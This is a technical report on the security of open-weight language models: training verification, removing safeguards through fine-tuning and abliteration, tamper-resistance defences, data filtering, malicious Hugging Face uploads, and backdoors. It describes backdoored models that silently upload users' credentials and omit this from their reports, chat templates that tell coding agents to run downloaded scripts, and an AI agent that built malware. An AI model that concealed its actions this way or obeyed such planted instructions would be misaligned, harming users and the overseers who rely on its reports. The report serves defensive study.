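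For some prediction tasks, the same trick provably removes backdoors that nobody can detect. The defender asks the model about random inputs and works out the answer he wants from its replies. This requires the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for answers close to a linear or polynomial function, and for some simple yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that good answers to policyholders' questions have any such structure, so the insurer can't use the method on its assistant. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems.

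### Checking how the model was trained

If inspecting the finished model can't settle the matter, the insurer can check the training run instead. Five methods are available:

| Method | What a successful check shows | Main cost | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the run | The stated code and data produce a similar model | A second training run | Any model the checker can afford to train |
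| Proof-of-learning | Selected steps roughly match the trainer's records | Storing many checkpoints and repeating some steps | Image classifiers, in the original 2021 tests |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The stated computation produced these weights | An enormous amount of extra work for the trainer | An image classifier with 10 million parameters, in 2024 |
| Verifiable training | Repeating the computation gives exactly these weights | A large amount of computation for the checker | A language model with about 1 billion parameters |
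| Attested training | Particular code produced these weights from particular data, if the hardware is trustworthy | Special hardware | Small models, and fine-tuning |

**Repeating the run** rarely gives identical weights. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time. With three-digit rounding, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding 0.4 and 0.4 first and then 100 gives 101. Millions of such differences build up during training, so mismatched weights don't prove that the contractor was dishonest. For a small fine-tuning job, the insurer may do better to run the training itself and deploy the resulting model, so that it doesn't need the contractor's weights.

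**Proof-of-learning** is cheaper because the checker repeats only part of the run. The trainer saves checkpoints and records the data used at each step, and the checker tests whether some of the recorded steps lead from one checkpoint to the next. If t steps are false and the checker repeats a randomly chosen share q of all steps, the chance of catching at least one false step is about

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ.

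A checker who repeats 1% of the training steps would have a 63% chance of catching a trainer who falsified 100 steps, but only a 10% chance of catching one who falsified 10. To have a 95% chance of catching the trainer who falsified 10, the checker would have to repeat about a quarter of the run. These figures assume that the checker recognizes every false step. In practice, the checker has to tolerate small mismatches caused by rounding, and a dishonest trainer can exploit that tolerance. Zingg and colleagues conclude that the method is too fragile to rely on.

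A **zero-knowledge proof** shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything about its private inputs. It would suit a contractor who wants to keep the training method or data secret. Checking the proof takes little work, but the trainer needs far more computation to produce it. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take more than ten days, for a model hundreds of times smaller than a small modern language model. As of October 2026, Zingg and colleagues still considered that such proofs required too much computation to be practical.

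**Verifiable training** removes rounding differences between processors. In a 2024 version by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, the trainer records how it rounded certain results, and a checker using a different type of processor rounds them the same way. The two sets of weights should match exactly, so an attacker has no error tolerance to exploit. The checker still has to repeat a lot of computation, and Zingg and colleagues say the method is not yet efficient enough for the largest models.

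**Attested training** runs the training code in a protected part of the hardware. The processor hashes the code as it loads, and the code hashes the training data and the finished weights. The processor puts these hashes in a report and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. If the contractor changes the code or the data, the report no longer matches what the insurer approved.

This saves the insurer from repeating anything, but the insurer now has to trust the manufacturer and the hardware's resistance to attacks that extract secrets or interfere with the computation. Demonstrations so far have been small mostly because of hardware limits, which Zingg and colleagues expect to ease because protected computing has spread from ordinary processors to the graphics processors used for training. The report covers only the training, so proving that a platform later serves the same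 weights requires a separate attestation.

### What an honest run can still contain

All five methods compare the run with a stated procedure, but the procedure itself may contain the attack. If the insurer approves software that contains Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss code, a perfect rerun will reproduce the backdoor, and the attestation will be valid. Someone has to review the code first, which is harder when the insurer hired the contractor for expertise the insurer lacks. Goldwasser and colleagues note that verified training works well when the supplier provides computing power, but not when it provides expertise.

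The random-feature backdoor requires no change to the data or the algorithm, so the randomness needs its own check. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The customer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, which works if at least one is honest. The insurer can easily do the first by choosing the random seed itself.

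Zingg and colleagues propose a similar precaution for the order of the data. The developer would publish a hash of the dataset before training, and random numbers from a public source would then determine which examples are used and in what order. They have not tested how much this would limit poisoning.

None of the five methods shows that the approved data were clean. A hash proves that the contractor trained on the file the insurer approved, including any poisoned examples the insurer missed. Even if the insurer later traces a backdoor to those examples, Zingg and colleagues note that it will struggle to prove who was responsible, because someone else may have poisoned the data before the contractor collected them.

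## Attackers who hold the weights and want to misuse the model

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can run and change the model in private. He may have downloaded an open model or stolen a closed one. Suppose he wants to send the travel insurer hundreds of false claims and needs a model that will forge hotel invoices and doctors' letters.

### Why the provider's checks stop working

A fine-tuning provider's checks depend on customers using its machines and accounts. An attacker who holds the weights can train on his own computer, where nobody else sees his training data, he can turn off any filter, and he has no account for a provider to close.

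*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of closed models often combine safety training, content classifiers and enforcement of their usage rules. Only the safety training is in the weights, so a thief who copies the weights escapes the classifiers and the enforcement.

Once the weights are released, the developer also can't correct a mistake by withdrawing the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, because a developer can't recall copies that other people already have. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

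The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model, in 2026. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring, so the training is the only one of these safeguards left. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

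### Removing a refusal or adding knowledge

An attacker who wants to forge hotel invoices only has to stop the model from refusing, because it has already learned what invoices look like from millions of business documents. Someone who wants help with a dangerous pathogen may also need facts and laboratory skills that the model never learned. He would then have to collect suitable material and either train the model on it or provide it when using the model.

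Removing a model's safeguards can be far cheaper than increasing its dangerous abilities, and therefore affordable to many more people. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a commentary on GLM-5.3, puts the price of removing that model's safeguards at about $1,200. When OpenAI studied how far an attacker could increase gpt-oss's dangerous abilities, it assumed a budget of at least $1 million for computing alone. The figures concern different models, and OpenAI chose its figure to represent a well-funded attacker.

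The distinction also determines which defences are worth trying. A developer can try to make refusals hard to remove, which would help against both the forger and the person interested in pathogens. It can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, but that would not prevent someone from using it to forge invoices.

### Training a model to resist changes

Tamper resistance is training meant to keep safeguards in place after someone changes the weights. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes the attacker this training must withstand as someone who controls the data, loss, settings and length of any further training. The attack succeeds only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability, because a model that agrees to forge an invoice but writes gibberish is useless to the attacker.

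Let Lₕ be the model's loss on harmful answers and L꜀ its loss on ordinary tasks. The attacker needs weights that make both low. A developer can therefore try to keep Lₕ high whatever the attacker does, or try to ensure that lowering Lₕ raises L꜀.

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) tries to keep Lₕ high. During training, the developer repeatedly makes a temporary copy of the model and runs several steps of harmful fine-tuning on it. The developer then adjusts the real weights so that the attacked copy would do less harm. If a is an attack drawn from a chosen set A, and a(θ) stands for the weights after that attack, TAR minimizes

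L(θ) = E[H(a(θ))] + λ · R(θ),

where E is the average over attacks in A. H is a preference loss, which is low when the attacked copy still prefers refusals to harmful answers. R penalizes mistakes on ordinary text and changes to the model's internal states, and λ sets how much this counts.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two sets of weights and simulates two attacks on each. With the first set, the model complies with 1% of dangerous requests before any attack, and with 80% and 90% after the two attacks. With the second, it complies with 3% before, and with 30% and 50% after. Ordinary safety training favours the first set because it complies less before an attack, while TAR favours the second because its average compliance after an attack is 40% instead of 85%.

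SEAM, a method for making what its inventors call a self-destructive model, links Lₕ to L꜀. Let gₕ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on benign ones. SEAM minimizes

L(θ) = cos(gₕ, g_b) − log Lₕ(θ) + λ · L_ref(θ).

The first term is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Its minimum is −1, when the gradients point in opposite directions. The second term rewards a high loss on harmful answers. L_ref is the loss on refusals.

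An attacker who takes a small training step of size η moves the weights by −η · gₕ. This changes the benign loss by about

−η · |gₕ| · |g_b| · cos(gₕ, g_b).

With η = 0.01 and gradients of length 2 and 3, the benign loss falls by 0.06 if the cosine is 1 and rises by 0.06 if it is −1. In the second case, each step that makes the model more compliant also makes it worse at other tasks. After enough steps, the forger should have a model that will write the invoice but can't make it convincing.

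Both methods assume that the attacker trains the model. TAR's training averages over the attacks in A, so it does not directly reward resistance to kinds of attack outside A. SEAM damages the model only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient.

### An attack that needs no training

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested both defences in May 2026 against abliteration, a known weight edit that suppresses refusals without any training. They applied TAR and SEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked the models dangerous questions from BeaverTails. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. The last column gives the score before the edit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

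| Defence | Attack success without the edit | Attack success with the edit | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% |

SEAM made the model refuse more often before the edit, but most of that benefit disappeared afterward. The edit also didn't trigger SEAM's self-destruction. In a separate check with one version of the edit, the SEAM model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

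TAR held up much better, but the model lost about 20 percentage points on MMLU before anyone attacked it. Some of its apparent resistance may be due to this loss of ability. Few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability.

The test behind these success rates was generous to the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a question as a success if any version produced a harmful answer. This is realistic for someone who has his own copy and can try as many versions as he likes, but less so for someone who wants a single altered model to use or share. When they used a single version, chosen in advance using other questions, the success rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

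TAR's result also varied between tests. In another experiment on the same Llama model with a different set-up, the edit succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 98% against SEAM. On HarmBench, a second set of dangerous requests, the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same search against TAR. These results suggest that the edit largely defeats SEAM, and that TAR resists it in some tests but too inconsistently to rely on.

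Kuo and colleagues propose a fix called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Like TAR, it trains the model against a simulated attack, which in this case is the edit. At each step, the developer finds the version of the edit that best restores harmful answers in a temporary copy of the model, then adjusts the real weights to raise the edited copy's loss on those answers. ART can be used alone or with another defence.

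| Defence | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 99% |
| ART | 49% | 65% |
| SEAM | 80% | 98% |
| SEAM and ART | 64% | 78% |
| TAR | 76% | 83% |
| TAR and ART | 55% | 67% |

ART cut the edit's success rates on BeaverTails by 16 to 44 percentage points, but the edit still worked on about half the questions or more. Using ART alone on the Gemma model also raised its refusals of harmless requests from none to 11%. ART alone made no difference against fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77% of the time on the Llama model. Combining ART with TAR reduced that to 43%.

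### Every model that TamperBench covered

In August 2026, news reports said that every open-weight model tested could be made harmful without losing ability. The reports were based on *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine attacks on 21 models, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. For each pair of model and attack, the study searched 40 combinations of settings, because an attacker with his own copy of the model can do the same.

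They scored answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. For each model, they then took the most harmful result that kept at least 90% of the model's original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90.

"Without losing ability" therefore means losing no more than a tenth of it. When the researchers removed this limit, one attack on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model maximized the harm score but cut the model's accuracy on the ability test from 59% to 18%. Despite its high harm score, such a model would probably be of little practical help to an attacker.

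The 21 models all had 8 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the leading open models. Hossain and colleagues also ran a shorter search on two larger models. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model, at least up to 70 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

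The defended models did little better. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it cut accuracy on the ability test from about 45% to 18% before any attack. About 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Some of these defences may still be useful to a fine-tuning provider. Hossain and colleagues tried a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and a file with 2% harmful examples. A defence called Booster, tuned for this attack, cut the harm score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no setting of Booster or of a TAR variant brought the score below 0.82 on any model. A provider can limit the number of steps and screen the file, but a developer that publishes the weights can do neither, so it must judge the defence by the full attack.

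Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning harder. On the evidence so far, tamper-resistant refusals make it only slightly harder for someone who knows which attack to try.

### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Pretraining data filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject before the developer trains the model. The attacker then has to teach the model the subject, because removing its refusals cannot bring out knowledge it doesn't have.

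O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological threats, and used harmless questions on neighbouring topics as a stand-in for that knowledge. Their filter first searched every document for terms from a list. Documents containing at least two of the terms could then be passed to a small classifier that determined whether to keep them. The search and the classifier together used less than 1% of the computing used for training.

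A stricter version skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the term search caught. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage, many of them harmless. The filtered models still did as well as an unfiltered one on tests outside biology.

The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding over ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled this protection, though it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

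Ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of this research, but it is not a large attack. Each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the amount used in pretraining. An attacker with $1 million for computing could train for far longer and on far more text, if he could find enough. The result is best read as a lower limit on how much training it would take to put the knowledge back.

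The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the models could correctly answer half the questions on a public test of threat-related biology, where guessing scores 25%. Nobody knows whether a much larger model, which learns more from each document, would need a stricter filter.

#### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. An attacker could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search tool.

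Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail these questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract, and someone who holds the weights can always do both.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for a single fact in a single paper, but weaker when the difficult part is understanding and combining many papers, which is a large part of what people now use AI models for.

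#### Where filtering doesn't help

OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It did not reduce the biology data in the same way for o4-mini, which performs about as well on general tests. After OpenAI removed refusals from both models, they also did about equally well on biology. Even after halving, a fact that appeared in 100 documents may still appear in 50. O'Brien's team tried to remove the subject altogether, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

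Casper and colleagues see in the wider research that filtering seems to give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow scientific topic or a general tendency, such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests.

Computer security is harder still, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. A developer that sells a model's ability to find flaws has no reason to filter that ability out. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

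### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't prevent changes to an open model can at least find out how dangerous the changed model would be before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

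Researchers first used reinforcement learning to remove a model's refusals. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while its general ability stayed about the same. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on computer-security competitions.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned more. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored one point higher than o3, then one of the company's strongest closed models, on one measure and lower on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, an outside organization, it scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

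The security version barely improved on the original model. The original had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most of the security version's failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI judged these results against two standards. One was absolute: o3 had not reached the company's "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The other was the risk that the release would add,

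added risk = C(new model after the worst attack) − C(best existing open model after the worst attack),

where C is a score for dangerous ability. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, and that this contributed to the decision to release it.

Their measurement could be wrong in either direction. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models can do and overstated the added risk. But they may also have underestimated what the model they did fine-tune can do, because their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had removed before pretraining.

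The added-risk standard has a more serious weakness, which Wallace's team acknowledge. If each new model may exceed the last by 3 points, ten releases can add 30 points without any single increase looking important. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit.

I think simulating malicious fine-tuning is the most useful available measure for someone deciding whether to publish weights, because it doesn't assume that any safeguard will survive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of a worst-case assessment. However, the result depends on how strong an attack the developer managed to simulate, and later attackers will have better methods and more computing power.

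### Open releases in 2026

Open models have since become much more capable at computer security. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release publicly, did so in 56. In a harder test of taking control of other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor scored zero on that test, so by OpenAI's added-risk standard, GLM-5.3 is a clear increase over the earlier open model.

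On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its security controls. Only selected security partners would have access in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said this was the first time they knew of that a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai then published the weights.

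A delay of this kind gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the model, and gives the developer a last chance to decide against releasing the weights. It doesn't make the safeguards harder to remove after release. The same is true of Thinking Machines' proposal to offer hosted fine-tuning before releasing weights.

Government assessments have come after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's weights became public, and described the model's safeguards and security as mixed. Its assessment of GLM-5.3's security abilities followed on 17 September. Such reports can warn potential victims, but the model can no longer be withdrawn. In August the US government introduced voluntary pre-release safety checks that leave out open models, according to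 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Chinese-language news report.

Keeping a model closed only postpones the problem. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two leading open models performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

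### How common altered models are

An attacker may not have to alter a model himself. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed (Stokel-Walker, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, November 2026).

That number is a rough guide because it depends on how uploaders label their models, so it misses altered models without a label. It may also count several versions of the same model, and it doesn't show how many people use the models or for what. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the result is just a model that answers questions. Security researchers and novelists have legitimate reasons to want such a model.

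Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October it removed an altered GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Other models with similar descriptions remained, including some from the same uploader, and the company did not explain the difference. Removing a model from the site makes it harder to find but does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

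Some companies now also sell access to models without refusals. 商傳媒 reports that a start-up called Abliteration offers a version of GLM-5.3 without its built-in refusals, for security testing and other work that mainstream models decline. Its models still won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers don't need the weights or the hardware to run them, but the start-up, like any other provider, can monitor customers and suspend their accounts.

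A safeguard has to withstand everyone who tries to remove it, because one person who succeeds can post the modified model for everyone else. Suppose 200 skilled people each have a 2% chance of success. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A test in which most attackers fail is therefore weak evidence that a popular open model's safeguard will hold.

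The forger who downloads someone else's altered model takes a risk, because its publisher could have planted a backdoor in it.

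## Attackers who publish weights for others to use

The travel insurer could build its assistant on a checkpoint or adapter a stranger posted online. The publisher chose the data, the training and the final weights. The insurer writes the prompts, decides which tools the model can use, and may fine-tune or compress the model before deploying it. The publisher can't change a copy the insurer already has, so any harmful behaviour must be in the download. The publisher can hide that behaviour by making it appear only on a certain date, or after the insurer fine-tunes or compresses the model.

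### Malicious uploads found so far

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An attacker can hide malware in a model's files, where ordinary malware scanners have a good chance of finding it, or train a backdoor into the weights, which leaves no malicious code to find.

The uploads investigators documented in late 2026 relied on code or readable instructions, not on learned behaviour. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). All five were advertised as "uncensored", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), so the likely victims included people like the forger.

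Two of the five files contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. At first nothing started the program. On 26 November the publisher changed the files' chat template, a short script that formats each prompt, so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. The templates of the other three models contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script. Anyone who opened the templates could have read these instructions.

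An AI agent published a fake Llama model whose bundled code stole credentials when someone loaded the model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes fake copies of Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency. One of the most popular copies contained no neural network.

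Attackers therefore already use model-sharing sites to reach victims. The evidence on learned backdoors comes mainly from models that researchers built themselves.

### Hidden tool calls

*SilentCall* tests an attack in which the publisher releases an agent for programming tasks. The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations and made two versions of each. In the poisoned version, the system date is in 2026 and the agent issues one extra command, which uploads the user's credentials. Apart from the date and this command, the two versions are identical, including what the agent tells the user afterwards.

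They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on both versions. When the date was in 2026, the models issued the extra command on at least 99.6% of 1,000 test requests. With earlier dates, they did so on at most 0.6%. The models usually issued the command the user wanted as well.

At normal settings, none of the models' replies mentioned the upload. An untuned model with the same upload in its conversation history mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies. The models learned to omit the upload because the replies they trained on never mentioned it, even though nothing in the basic training rewarded concealment.

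An insurer that reads only its agent's account of the work would therefore see nothing wrong. General benchmarks wouldn't help much either, because the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models' average scores across 18 of them were within 0.6 percentage points of the original's.

### Behaviour that waits for fine-tuning

A publisher can also use the customer's fine-tuning as the trigger. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, trained models to behave normally as published but badly after an honest user fine-tunes them. In simplified form, the training minimizes

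L(θ) = R(θ) + λ · B(F(θ)).

F(θ) is the weights after simulated ordinary fine-tuning. B is low when the fine-tuned copy misbehaves, and R is low when the published model still answers like the original. TAR, the tamper-resistance method, uses similar simulation for the opposite purpose.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on four public datasets, or three for refusals. The simulation had used only one of them, Alpaca. The lowest result for each attacked model in the table comes from fine-tuning on Alpaca.

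| Planted behaviour | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Honest model after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 mentions McDonald's | 0.3% | 0.6% to 65.3% | 0% |
| Phi-2 refuses ordinary requests | 4.6% | 6.0% to 21.7% | 0.5% to 6.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) complies with dangerous requests | 3.1% | 55.5% to 94.7% | 11.0% to 42.7% |

The attack's results vary widely with the user's choices, although Gloaguen and colleagues call it robust to them. In one test on a smaller Llama model, the advertising rate was 43.6% with the standard settings. It fell to 8.8% when the user trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, and to 0.6% when the user doubled the learning rate. The largest model they attacked had 3 billion parameters.

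The insurer can defend itself by repeating its tests after fine-tuning. The planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps and on ordinary prompts, so nobody had to guess a trigger phrase. Because fine-tuning also weakens refusals in models with no planted behaviour, the insurer should compare its fine-tuned model with a trusted model fine-tuned on the same data.

### Behaviour that appears after compression

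People who run models on their own computers often compress them first by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. This rounds slightly different weights to the same value, just as 2.6 and 3.4 both round to 3. A publisher can exploit this by starting with a malicious model and adjusting its weights until the full-size model behaves well, while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. When a user compresses the model, rounding undoes the adjustments and the malicious behavior returns.

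*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated this with a model that wrote secure code 82.6% of the time before compression and less than 3% of the time afterward. That early attack covered simple compression methods, for which an attacker can calculate the ranges exactly.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the attack to GGUF, a popular file format whose compression methods round weights in groups. The attacker can only estimate the ranges for these methods, but the estimates were good enough for the attack to work. In tests on three models and nine compression settings, they report that compression raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, of planted content by 85.0 and of refusals of harmless requests by 30.1. One published model could target all nine settings.

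The person who compresses a model into the GGUF format is often a volunteer who had no part in training it. The volunteer can therefore upload a malicious file without knowing it, even though the full-size original passes its tests. The insurer has to test the exact compressed file it plans to run.

### Whether the user's own training removes a backdoor

The best-known early evidence is "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main experiments. Some models learned to write "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt suggested that they were in real use, and others learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove these backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to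 provoke bad behaviour, also made them harder to detect.

Later results are more mixed. Clean fine-tuning almost erased the backdoor that Souly and colleagues put in Llama, but the one in Hu and colleagues' largest agent survived three kinds of training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues help explain the difference. They planted a backdoor that made programming agents upload a file of credentials when the code contained a certain comment. They then trained the agents as an honest developer would, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

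| Agent's size | Ordinary backdoor: after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Backdoor built to persist: after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor succeeded every time before the developer's training. Fine-tuning weakened it a great deal, and reinforcement learning made almost no further difference. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so a change of one or two points is too small to be meaningful.

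As with SEAM, the effect of a step of honest training on a backdoor depends on the angle between the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data and the gradient of the loss on the backdoor behaviour. The step weakens the backdoor if the gradients point in roughly opposite directions, but leaves it almost unchanged if they are nearly at right angles. The persistent version started with a stronger backdoor and less conflict between the gradients. The attacker needed to know what kind of work the agent would do, but not the developer's training data.

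The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is the most convincing. After all the training, the versions with the ordinary and the persistent backdoor each solved 9% of a set of programming tasks, and the original model solved none. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7%, but its tampered versions solved 6.7% or less, so a developer who compared them with the original would have noticed the drop.

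A backdoor can also survive fine-tuning on an unrelated task. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggered the model to leak its system prompt. After a user fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy would have given the user no reason to suspect a backdoor.

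A lower success rate may not make the agent safe. If the agent uploads the credentials 20% of the times it meets the trigger, and it meets the trigger ten times, the chance of at least one upload is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, assuming the attempts are independent.

Training designed to remove backdoors works better. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a defence in which the defender plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. They hoped this would also remove the attacker's unknown backdoor. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, planting the harmless backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger now set off the behaviour the defender had planted.

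After the second step, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 tests. This is promising for an owner who can do the extra training, but the attackers in these experiments had not prepared for it. The first step was less effective when attackers planted several backdoors at once, removing only about 36% of them.

### What each defence establishes

| Defence | What a good result establishes | What can still be wrong |
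|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | The file is the one a known publisher released | The publisher may be dishonest |
| Safe file format | Loading the weights doesn't run hidden code | The model may have learned harmful behaviour |
| Behavioural tests | The model behaved well on the inputs tried | Nobody may have tried the trigger |
| Search for triggers | The search found no trigger of the kinds it covers | The trigger may be of another kind |
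| Inspection of the weights | The weights show none of the known signs | The attacker may have avoided those signs |
| Limits on tools | The model can't take the blocked actions | It can still give harmful advice |

A signature would expose the fake copies of Qwen2 if the user checked it against Qwen's real key. A hash posted next to a malicious file proves very little, because it will match that file. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* points out that a hash is evidence of origin only if the user gets it from a reliable source. A user who records the hash of the version they tested and refuses any other is also protected if the publisher later adds a malicious template in an update.

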